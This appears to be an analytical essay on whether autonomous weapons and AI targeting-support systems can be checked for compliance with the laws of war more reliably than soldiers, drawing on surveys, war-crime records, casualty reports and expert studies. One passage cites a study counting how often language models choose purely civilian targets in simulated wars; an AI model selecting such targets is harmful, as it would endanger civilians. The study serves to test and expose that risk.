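# Can machine compliance with the laws of war be verified better than human compliance?

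## The laws of war, targeting machines and what verification means

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how states and armed groups may fight. Most of it is set out in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols, and customary rules bind even states that never joined a given treaty. In 2019 the states that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed that IHL applies fully to those weapons, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) recount in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

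Soldiers break the laws of war, sometimes in anger and sometimes by mistake, and nobody has a full count of how often. Since the late 2000s, some roboticists and lawyers have argued that a machine could follow these laws more reliably than a soldier, and that outsiders could check its conduct more easily because engineers can test it before use and record what it does. Verification means gathering evidence that lets someone other than the actor judge whether the actor obeyed the rules. An army may obey the law, but its compliance is unverified if it can't show anyone the evidence.

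### Three rules and one building

Suppose a commander is considering an air strike on a five-storey apartment block. According to intelligence reports, there is an enemy command post on the ground floor. About thirty civilians live on the floors above.

The first rule, distinction, requires parties to a conflict to "at all times distinguish between the civilian population and combatants", in the treaty wording that the legal scholars Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller quote in *Beyond the Ban*. The parties must also distinguish civilian objects from military objectives. A block of flats is ordinarily a civilian object. It becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes to the enemy's military action, so the command post, if it is really there, makes the building one. The residents remain civilians, and the attacker may not aim at them unless they take a direct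 part in the fighting. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, which the computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2012) quotes in *Killing Made Easy*, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so a man carrying boxes through the front door is treated as one until the evidence indicates otherwise.

The strike is not unlawful merely because the commander expects it to kill some of the residents. Proportionality forbids an attack only if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Two conscientious commanders might disagree about whether hitting one radio operator justifies four deaths, though few would say it justifies thirty.

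Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to verify the target and reduce the harm. The commander might have a second source confirm that the post is still in use, choose a smaller bomb, or wait for an hour when most residents are out. The duty continues while the aircraft is on its way, so if children appear in the courtyard, the commander may have to call the attack off.

Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker knew, or should have known, at the time. If the command post moved out an hour before the strike and nobody could reasonably have found that out, the strike may kill thirty civilians without violating the law. A commander who bombed without checking still broke the rule on precautions, even if the target turned out to be military and no civilians were there. The number of civilian deaths is therefore not enough to determine whether an attack was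 lawful. Assessing compliance requires the facts about who and what was in the building, and a record of what the attacker had reason to believe.

### Weapons that select and software that proposes

Two kinds of machine are used in decisions like this one. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to approve.

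States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, but the one above is close to the working definition of Boulanin and colleagues. Such a weapon carries a target profile, a set of sensor readings that represents a type of target, and applies force when its surroundings match the profile. The people who launch it may not know exactly what it will hit, where, or when. Simple versions are decades old. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, can search for, track and fire at incoming threats by itself. The Israeli Harpy circles until it picks up a radar signal, compares it with a database and dives on any radar that the database does not list as friendly. It cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school, as Sharkey (2012) points out in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*.

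On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone, apparently heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this and other wrecks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to a New York Times story relayed by the Norwegian site Tu.no (2026) in *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*. Full autonomy does not seem to be the norm yet. *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication"), from the Ukrainian agency УНН (2026), describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

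Decision support is used on a far larger scale. The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, which analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record" in March 2026, and the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of that war. That is about one target every 86 seconds. By September more than 100,000 people were using the system, a Pentagon official said at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

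For verification, the two kinds of machine differ mostly in where an investigator has to look. An autonomous weapon selects the particular target itself. With decision support, the selection depends on both the software and the person who approves its proposal, so the investigator has to reconstruct what each contributed.

### Arkin's claim and Sharkey's reply

The argument for machines owes much to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army partly funded. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin (2010) gives six reasons why robots might one day outperform soldiers. The first is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure holding something long has perhaps a second to decide whether to shoot, and may die by waiting. A commander can send a robot closer for a better view and accept its loss.

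Robots also need not have fear or anger. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. He expects robots to have better sensors than human eyes and to combine data from many sources faster than people can. He also thinks they could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they have already settled on. He cites this as a likely factor in the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

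Arkin's remaining reason is that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor all parties on the battlefield and report infractions. He suggests that their presence alone might prevent some. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he added that they could provide evidence. This part of his argument bears most directly on verification, and it does not require the robot to be armed. An unarmed drone with a good camera could do the same job while soldiers made the decisions.

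Arkin expected the machines to be imperfect and did not claim that they already existed. He thought the goal attainable "but not soon and not easily", chiefly in narrow, well-bounded situations. The unsolved problems he listed included telling combatants from noncombatants and making clear who is responsible for what a robot does. His laboratory's prototype, a software check on lethal force called the ethical governor, had run only in simulation.

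Sharkey's reply is, in effect, that Arkin draws his evidence about soldiers from surveys and histories of actual wars, but his evidence about robots from a design. Sharkey objects that the governor depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has built. It has no sensors of its own and no way to tell a wounded soldier from a baby. He calls this "hopeware". That soldiers sometimes behave badly is no evidence of how a machine would behave, and Sharkey would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails, and then on training and monitoring them better. Soldiers can be monitored too, so if the advantage of a machine is that it keeps records, the fair comparison is with a soldier who wears a camera.

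Parts of Sharkey's case are out of date. He wrote in 2012 that sensors could let a robot detect that something was human and not much else, and he thought limited visual discrimination in narrow conditions might be possible within fifty years. Fourteen years later, armies are using target-recognition software in two large wars. His logical point has held up better, because armies have adopted these machines much faster than researchers have measured their compliance. Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of humans and autonomous weapons on compliance with IHL, although they suspect that machines will eventually comply better in some situations because stress and fatigue impair human judgement.

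The limited field evidence so far gives Arkin little support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. It found no evidence that the technology reduced harm, and civilian harm increased when the technology was introduced. Other aspects of the campaign may have changed at the same time, and more harm does not necessarily mean more violations.

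### Fewer violations, visible violations, and someone to answer for them

The statement that machines comply "better and more verifiably" combines three claims: that machines violate IHL less often, that their violations are easier to detect, and that their violations are easier to assign to someone. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. IHL binds states and people, so a machine cannot strictly violate it, and "machine violation" here means an unlawful attack that follows from what a machine selected or recommended.

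A small drone that picks its own target under jamming and explodes on it might make fewer errors than a frightened gunner but leave nothing to inspect, because the explosion destroys its memory. The Ukrainian investigators could study the Zaporizhzhia drone only because enough of it survived. A decision support system might make a great many mistakes, but an auditor could find most of them if the system stores every recommendation, the data behind it and the name of the officer who approved it.

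Detection does not guarantee that anyone will answer for the harm, either. Suppose a log records that the software classed an ambulance as an ammunition truck. The programmers did not foresee the error, the commander relied on a system that had passed its tests, and the approving officer had forty seconds to decide. Lawyers speak of an accountability gap when no one can fairly or legally be held responsible for what a machine did. Boulanin and colleagues treat the ability to trace a weapon's effects back to human agents as one of the conditions for using it lawfully.

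With soldiers, the problem tends to come earlier, in establishing what they did. Sharkey observes that humans err and behave unethically but "can also be held accountable", whereas nobody can punish a robot. That is right, but a soldier can be held accountable only if someone knows what they did. When no witnesses survive a killing, the soldier who did it is clearly responsible, but there is usually no case.

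Mixing up the frequency of violations with their visibility leads to a specific mistake when people compare records. The relation between them is simple:

recorded violations = decisions × violation rate × detection rate

Suppose soldiers and a machine each make 10,000 attack decisions and each violate the law in 1% of them, committing 100 violations. Investigators detect 5% of the soldiers' violations, or 5, and 80% of the machine's, or 80, because the machine logs nearly everything. The machine appears to have committed sixteen times as many violations only because it is better observed. The table repeats the calculation for other machines, again with illustrative figures.

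| Actor (10,000 decisions each) | Violation rate | Actual violations | Detection rate | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1% | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Machine with a full log | 1% | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Machine with a full log, half the violation rate | 0.5% | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Machine with a full log, one-sixteenth the violation rate | 0.0625% | about 6 | 80% | 5 |
| Machine that leaves almost no trace | 4% | 400 | 1% | 4 |

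A machine that violates the law half as often as the soldiers still has eight times as many recorded violations. To match their recorded total, it would have to violate the law one-sixteenth as often as they do. The machine with the fewest recorded violations in the table commits the most violations. A defence ministry that ranked its forces by recorded violations would therefore reward poor record-keeping.

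In real records, reviewers also make the opposite error, marking lawful attacks as violations. In the example, 9,900 of the machine's 10,000 decisions are lawful. If reviewers wrongly flag just 1% of those, they add 99 false entries to the 80 true ones, and more than half of the recorded violations are then false.

The number of violations depends on how many attacks an army carries out as well as on its violation rate. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that armies currently deploy targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Suppose such a system cuts the violation rate from 1% to 0.5% but raises the number of attacks from 10,000 to 30,000. Violations would rise from 100 to 150, even though each attack is less likely to be unlawful.

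To calculate a violation rate from a record, an analyst must remove the false entries, then divide the remaining violations by the number of decisions and by the detection rate. For a machine with a log, testers can estimate the detection rate by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. For soldiers, estimating it requires knowing how many violations went unreported. The number of decisions soldiers made is often a guess too, because a patrol that looks at a suspicious car and holds its fire may leave no record.

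## How soldiers' compliance is checked and what the records show

If a soldier at a checkpoint in Iraq fires at a car that does not slow down and kills the driver, a civilian, the soldier may have reasonably mistaken the driver for a suicide bomber, or may have fired out of anger. To find out which, somebody needs to know what the soldier had learned about the rules and what orders applied that day. A witness has to speak up and a commander has to look into the shooting. Detectives may then investigate, and a court may hear the case. Some evidence disappears at each step.

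### From training to trial

Armies keep good records of training, but the records mostly show who attended. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) describes an American brigade in Iraq whose logs showed that every soldier had completed a course on battlefield ethics, but could not show what any of them would do at a checkpoint. Exercises come closer to testing behaviour, but the US Defense Department's Office of Inspector General found that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had left the reporting of law-of-war violations out of its exercises.

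Rules of engagement turn the law into orders about when troops may fire in a particular operation. The written rules stay on file, but there is usually no record of what a sergeant tells the squad before a patrol, and those instructions can differ from the written rules. An investigator who has the written rules may therefore not know which rules the unit followed. In a 2006 survey, 11% of American soldiers in Iraq said that members of their unit "modified" the rules to accomplish the mission, and 6% said that members ignored them.

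Investigators can often reach no witnesses except a soldier's comrades, who might stay quiet because they depend on one another for their lives or because they fear retaliation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found no substantiated reprisals against people who reported alleged violations in the areas of Central Command and Africa Command between 2013 and 2022. This finding is hard to interpret, because there would also be few reprisals if hardly anyone reported violations.

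If someone does speak up, American policy requires any possible, suspected or alleged violation to be reported once there is credible information about it. An officer has to decide what is credible, and the suspects may be that officer's own troops. GAO found that neither Central Command nor one of its subordinate commands had kept comprehensive records of allegations. The news site The Lever reported that officials there could not explain why a document tracking alleged violations for 2017 was missing.

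Criminal investigators usually arrive later still, when the car may be gone and the driver buried. A court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a case with one frightened witness and no body is likely to fail. Commanders can also punish a soldier without a trial, through extra duty, a demotion or a reprimand, which leaves no criminal conviction. The public has no right to see the files on many of these punishments. It also has no right to the files on cases that end in dismissal or acquittal, which the military often destroys. *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (Pulitzer Center, 2024) describes how reporters for the podcast *In the Dark* learned this when they requested the files.

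### What soldiers admit

Anonymous surveys avoid many of these losses because they ask soldiers directly. The US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) conducted the best-known one in Iraq between August and October 2006. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held focus groups, according to the Army's press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). It was the first of these teams to ask about ethics. It chose the units that had seen the most combat, according to an Associated Press story in the Sun Journal, so its results do not represent the whole force.

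Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines surveyed agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines considered torture acceptable to save a comrade's life. General David Petraeus, who commanded the forces in Iraq, responded to the survey with a letter to the troops about their values, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*.

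The table compares the soldiers' answers about conduct and reporting with those the brigade in Warner and colleagues' study gave before and after its ethics course.

| Share of soldiers who said that they… | MHAT IV, 2006 (1,320) | Brigade before the course (397) | Brigade after the course (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| insulted or cursed at noncombatants | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| damaged private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 5% |
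| hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | not in the published table | 9% | 3% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36% | 36% | 59% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 42% | 64% |

According to the Army's press release, about 10% of soldiers and Marines reported damaging property or hitting someone. That combined figure is hard to reconcile with the 13% of soldiers who reported damaging property, so the Army may have adjusted the answers in one of the two publications.

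The true figures are probably higher, because some soldiers may have doubted that the survey was anonymous, and each decided for themselves what was "necessary". The team asked soldiers whether they would report a comrade who killed an innocent person, but the published results include no question about whether they had killed one themselves.

As a rough calculation from the survey answers on reporting, suppose four soldiers see a comrade kill a civilian and each has a 44% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.56⁴, or about 90%. But soldiers in a squad share loyalties, leaders and often an account of what happened. If all four follow the lead of one, the chance is only 44%. Even that figure may be too high, because telling a survey team that one would report a friend is easier than doing it.

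### An ethics course in the middle of a war

A second Army survey in 2007 showed no improvement, and the general commanding one division in Iraq ordered a course for all its soldiers. The course took 60 to 90 minutes. Officers and sergeants showed their own subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what the soldiers on screen should have done. In one clip, a soldier must decide whether a child is an enemy combatant. Warner and colleagues had survey answers from 397 soldiers in one brigade, collected some months before the course. About three months after it, they surveyed 500 randomly chosen soldiers from the same brigade, and 421 answered.

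Admitted property damage fell by almost two thirds, and far more soldiers said they would report a comrade. The number who admitted hitting or kicking a civilian fell from 24 to 14, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The study had no control group, and the researchers could not follow individual soldiers because the answers were anonymous. They argue that the passage of time is an unlikely explanation, since soldiers who had been in Iraq longer tended to behave worse. The second group had also seen more combat, which was the strongest predictor of mistreatment. Post-traumatic stress did not predict mistreatment once the researchers controlled for combat.

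That defence is reasonable, but it does not show that the answers were true. A soldier whose own sergeant has explained that smashing furniture is misconduct may do it less often, or may just be less willing to admit it. Warner and colleagues think reluctance to admit misconduct is unlikely to explain the change, because the survey came months after the course and nobody in the unit could see the answers. But they had no outside record, such as complaints from Iraqi civilians, to check the answers against. Even after the course, more than a third of the soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

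### Cases and convictions

In November 2005 a bomb killed a Marine in Haditha, Iraq, and Marines from his squad then killed 24 civilians in the street and in nearby houses. Prosecutors charged four Marines with murder, but the charges against three of them were dismissed. The fourth, squad leader Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction of duty, lost rank and did not go to prison.

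The *In the Dark* reporters wanted to know whether this outcome was typical. Since the 1970s the Pentagon has required each service to keep a central collection of war-crimes reports, but the Navy, which is also responsible for the Marines, told the reporters that its collection held no records. The reporters sued the military repeatedly. Over four years they built a database from the files released through those lawsuits, press archives, human-rights reports and documents obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union.

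The reporters' database contains 781 possible war crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan that the military investigated, with more than 1,800 alleged victims. In at least 65% of the cases, investigators concluded that no crime had taken place. They dismissed some allegations even though soldiers had confessed to killings after returning home. In 151 cases they found probable cause to believe that someone had committed a crime, broken the rules of engagement or used force without justification. The reporters linked 572 alleged perpetrators to those 151 cases and found convictions for 130 of them, or 23%. Fewer than one in five of the 572 appear to have received any confinement, and the median sentence was eight months.

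These figures show that suspicions seldom end in a conviction. The real share is probably even lower than 23%, because the military keeps convicted soldiers' files longer and releases them more readily, so reporters can find convictions more easily. The figures cannot show how often American troops committed war crimes, because a dismissed case may have been a false allegation or a true one without enough evidence. The database also leaves out killings by drone strikes, which authorities do not usually treat as crimes.

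In the Australian case, the official reports were unreliable. The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force opened an inquiry in 2016 after a sociologist working with the special forces heard accounts of unlawful killings. Paul Brereton, a judge and army reservist, led it. Its report, published in redacted form in November 2020, found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan in 23 incidents, and linked 25 current or former members of the forces to those incidents as perpetrators or accessories. None of the killings was a disputable decision made in the heat of battle. Some soldiers carried spare weapons or radios to place beside bodies, so that the dead would look like combatants in the official photographs. An analyst counting violations from the patrol reports would have counted these deaths as lawful.

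The inquiry did not convict anyone, and its standard of "credible information" is lower than the one a criminal court applies. But it was more thorough than most commands' investigations of themselves, because it could compel witnesses to answer and lasted four years.

### Counting deaths from air strikes

When aircraft kill civilians, the US military usually reviews internally whether the reported deaths are credible. Azmat Khan of The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of these reviews, called casualty assessments. They cover Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018, according to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes flawed intelligence, faulty targeting and very little accountability.

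In July 2016, for example, American special forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar. They reported killing 85 fighters, but they had hit houses (Khan, reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page). None of the military's assessments contained a finding of wrongdoing. Officials admitted to Khan that the military had not looked for patterns across them (*The Civilian Casualty Files*, 2021).

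Khan and a sociologist had earlier checked 103 strikes in one area of northern Iraq by interviewing witnesses and officers. Khan told GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, that about one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. If the area was typical, the military was acknowledging roughly 3% of the strikes that killed civilians. Many of those strikes may have been lawful, so this figure is a detection rate for deaths, not violations. But officials who do not know that anyone died have no reason to ask whether the attack was legal.

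In the 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks. Independent monitors counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted three of these incidents in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). It acknowledged 80 deaths at the port of Ras Isa, 68 at a detention centre and five in the capital, Sanaa.

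Where the military accepted an incident, its count was close to the independent one. Airwars had recorded at least 84 deaths at the port and three or four in Sanaa. Most of the shortfall of about 70 deaths comes from incidents the military did not accept. Airwars had referred the three accepted incidents to the military, so it is unclear how many the Pentagon would have acknowledged without outside help. Human Rights Watch called the port attack an apparent war crime, but the Pentagon's acceptance of the deaths is not an admission that it broke the law.

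The office best placed to close such gaps is the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up in 2023 to help commands prevent and respond to civilian harm. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports from an unreleased Pentagon document that the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

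An official report in May had already warned that the centre lacked a data platform for tracking incidents, according to The Intercept (2026). In the report, officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands said that eliminating the money and staff for this work would increase the risk of civilian casualties. An AI assistant may process files faster, but it can't assess incidents that nobody has documented. The loss of records also makes it harder to compare soldiers with machines later, because those records are needed to assess how well soldiers complied.

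### Heller's case against the idealised soldier

Psychology offers another way to estimate how soldiers behave. Trabucco's co-author Kevin Jon Heller, who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, relied on it in his 2023 article *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of decisions, and acts on that reasoning.

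Human Rights Watch described children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. It argued that a human would recognise the fear and the game, and a machine might not. In Heller's version, the soldier has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified, and recently saw a close friend die, while the boys are fifteen and their guns look real. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

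Several experiments that Heller cites test what people see when they expect a threat. Researchers showed American military cadets a face and then, for a moment, a man holding a gun or a harmless object. The cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing the face of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. In another experiment, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands. When operators of the Patriot air defence system judged whether aircraft were hostile, they made more errors if misleading information came early in an aircraft's track, because they had formed a view and did not revise it enough.

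Stress and exhaustion make compliance worse. In a Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. When researchers made police officers anxious, their rate of wrong decisions about whether to shoot nearly doubled, to almost 20%. A harsh combat simulation impaired the mental performance of Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than being drunk impairs people's performance.

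Almost none of this research comes from combat. The subjects were mostly students, cadets, police officers and soldiers in exercises. Heller also appears to misdescribe at least one study, saying that Joshua Correll's 2002 experiments on shooting black and white suspects tested police officers, when the participants were students and members of the public. When Correll's team later tested police officers, the officers showed less racial bias than civilians in their decisions to shoot, so it is risky to assume that trained people fail in the same way as untrained ones.

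Heller does cite some cases from real operations. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and killed dozens of civilians. They mistook the hospital for a Taliban base, partly because it had the same type of arch as a real base nearby, though such arches are common in the region. In Kabul in 2021, a drone crew expected an attack from a particular kind of car, discounted signs that they were watching the wrong one, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

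These cases show that the biases found in the laboratory can contribute to deaths in war, but they don't show how often. They are well known because they went wrong, and nobody has counted the crews who started with the same kind of mistaken belief, checked it and held their fire.

Heller could reply that experiments probably understate the problem because real combat is louder, longer and more frightening. That seems right for fatigue and fear, but many experiments also make a person decide alone and within moments, while soldiers can sometimes take cover, wait or ask a comrade. The number of wrongful shootings also depends on how often soldiers meet an unarmed person who looks armed, and laboratory experiments can't measure that. We can therefore infer very little about the error rate at a checkpoint from a 20% error rate in a police exercise.

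The psychological research measures errors, only some of which are unlawful. The law judges attackers by what they knew or should have known, so a reasonable mistake about a fifteen-year-old with a realistic toy gun may not be a violation, although Heller treats the soldier's mistake in that example as a violation of distinction.

Sharkey proposed better training to address human weakness. Heller replies that attempts to train people out of their biases have mostly failed. Warnings about bias do little, and in a simulation of air defence at sea, experienced officers were as biased as trainees. Warner and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because their course dealt mainly with deliberate abuse and the failure to report it. Training may make soldiers less cruel without making them less likely to mistake a phone for a gun.

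The evidence about soldiers is strong enough to reject the idealised soldier as a standard. It does not support Heller's further claim that it is "only a matter of time" until autonomous weapons comply better than people, because that also depends on how the machines perform.

### The missing rate

Official files clearly miss a great deal of abuse. In the survey before the ethics course, 24 of 397 soldiers in the brigade admitted hitting or kicking a civilian unnecessarily within the first three to four months of their deployment. If they were typical of the brigade's 3,500 soldiers, about 210 soldiers had done so. The *In the Dark* database has 781 cases for all the American services in two long wars. The comparison is rough, because many of the assaults that soldiers admitted would not have qualified as war crimes of the kind that the reporters collected.

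No one can calculate a reliable violation rate per decision from these sources. The surveys count soldiers who did something at least once, the conviction data count suspects, and Khan's sample counts strikes that killed civilians, lawfully or not. None of them includes the total number of decisions, so a claim that a machine violates the law half as often as soldiers has no measured human rate behind it. Most of the figures come from the United States, one of the few countries whose military publicly reports the civilians it kills, so the evidence for most other forces is probably thinner. Some of the recent figures may not describe unaided humans, since American forces were already experimenting with AI targeting in Somalia.

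## Turning the law into rules a test can check

To measure how often a soldier or a machine breaks IHL, testers need somebody to decide beforehand which attacks in the test would be lawful. This is much easier under some rules than others.

### Recognising a tank and judging a person

Some questions of distinction have undisputed answers. An enemy tank is a military objective by its nature, so recognising one answers most of the legal question. Testers can park an enemy tank among lorries and farm machinery, fly a drone over the field and count how often its software picks out the tank.

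Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, which depends on what they are doing and why. Under guidance the International Committee of the Red Cross issued in 2009, the act must be likely to harm one side's military, or people and objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun position at the front therefore takes a direct part, but one who drives it from the factory to a port does not. A camera might record the same lorry and crates in both cases. Some governments also draw the line elsewhere, so two competent lawyers could label the same footage differently.

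Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them. Raised hands are fairly easy to detect. But a man lying still beside a rifle may be unconscious, or he may be waiting for a patrol to come closer.

In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020), the legal scholar Elliot Winter separates the ability to observe and recognise things from the ability to exercise judgement based on an awareness of the situation. This rule requires both, and software that finds every rifle in a picture may still lack the second. *Targeting People* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, makes a similar point about "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men who fit a pattern associated with terrorism. It reports the criticism that such patterns do not match the legal definitions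 closely enough. A test could show that software finds every group of armed men in a film without showing that anyone could lawfully attack them.

Testers can hire actors to surrender or to plant a fake bomb. The script then determines the right answer, but the test covers only what the scriptwriters thought of. With real footage, lawyers have to label each clip, so the score measures agreement with those lawyers. Flagrant cases are simpler to test, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) does by counting how often language models choose purely civilian targets in simulated wars.

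A wrong label is not necessarily a violation. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that the rule does not contain. That complaint is fair when critics demand perfection, since the law tolerates reasonable mistakes by soldiers. Testers therefore need to know whether the software identified the target correctly and, if it did not, whether reasonable people with the same information would have attacked. They can answer the first question by inspecting the target, but they need lawyers to answer the second.

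Lawyers also disagree about whether an autonomous weapon could pass at all. The ICRC's *The human nature of international humanitarian law*, a blog post that does not state the organisation's official position, contrasts the "best protections possible" with the "best protections humanly possible". A machine that identifies fighters in a crowd more accurately than people do complies better if the law aims at the best protections possible. But if the law requires a human decision, a machine that decides alone fails, however few civilians it kills.

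### How many deaths are too many

Researchers can test whether experts agree on proportionality. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) gave experts and laypeople the same two wartime scenarios and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

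The researchers tested whether the answers converged, whether they changed with the facts that ought to matter, and whether they resisted bias. The academics and officers responded to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract better than the laypeople did, but neither group reached reasonable agreement on the answers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. The institute employs one of the researchers. Officers may also answer a questionnaire differently from how they act in a war.

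Disagreement among the experts who grade a test limits what it can measure. Suppose ten experts each state the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept for destroying a particular radio station. Their limits are 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 40. A machine approves a strike that it expects to kill three people, and seven of the ten experts would approve it too. If testers compare the machine's answer with that of one expert picked at random, they will mark it correct 70% of the time. No machine or officer can do better on this case. Officers who split 70 to 30, as the experts do, would match the chosen expert only 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²), so they would appear to get 42% of such cases wrong.

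Testers could score only the cases on which all ten experts agree, but they would have to leave out every strike expected to kill between one and 40 civilians. A machine that approved all of those strikes would then get the same perfect score as one that approved none of them.

The choice of experts also matters. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, judgements of proportionality varied with the experts' ideology as well as the facts. A defence ministry that chose its own panel could therefore in effect set its own pass mark. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up to *Unreliable Protection* by three of the same researchers, concluded that the disagreement among experts casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance.

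Courts deal with this by asking whether a reasonable commander could have ordered the attack, which leaves room for honest disagreement. Trial judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried using a number in 2011, when they convicted two Croatian generals, Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač, over the shelling of towns. They treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a known military target as evidence that the gunners were not aiming at it. The appeals judges found no basis for the 200 metres in the evidence, and the tribunal acquitted both men in 2012. That number concerned distinction, where engineers can at least measure the gun's accuracy, whereas proportionality involves nothing comparable that they could measure.

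So testers cannot certify that a machine or an officer is right about proportionality, but they can find out more about the machine's consistency than the officer's. They can run the same case a thousand times, then vary the number of residents to find the point at which the software starts to refuse the strike. An officer who sees the same case twice may remember the first answer, and may decide differently when tired. If outsiders know the software's limit, they can object to it before a war. But a lax limit in software affects every strike, whereas the strict and lax limits of a thousand officers partly offset each other.

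Amichai Cohen, a program director at the Israel Democracy Institute, suggests looking at how an army decides and how it investigates afterwards, because nobody agrees on how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Precautions are easier to check. Just Security describes Israeli precedents for a duty to collect and verify information before an attack. After the 2002 killing of the Hamas leader Salah Shehade, in which 14 bystanders also died, an official commission stressed the importance of positive intelligence about civilians near the target. An auditor can turn that duty into questions with definite answers, such as whether anyone looked for civilians, how long before the strike they looked, and whether the attack stopped when children came into view.

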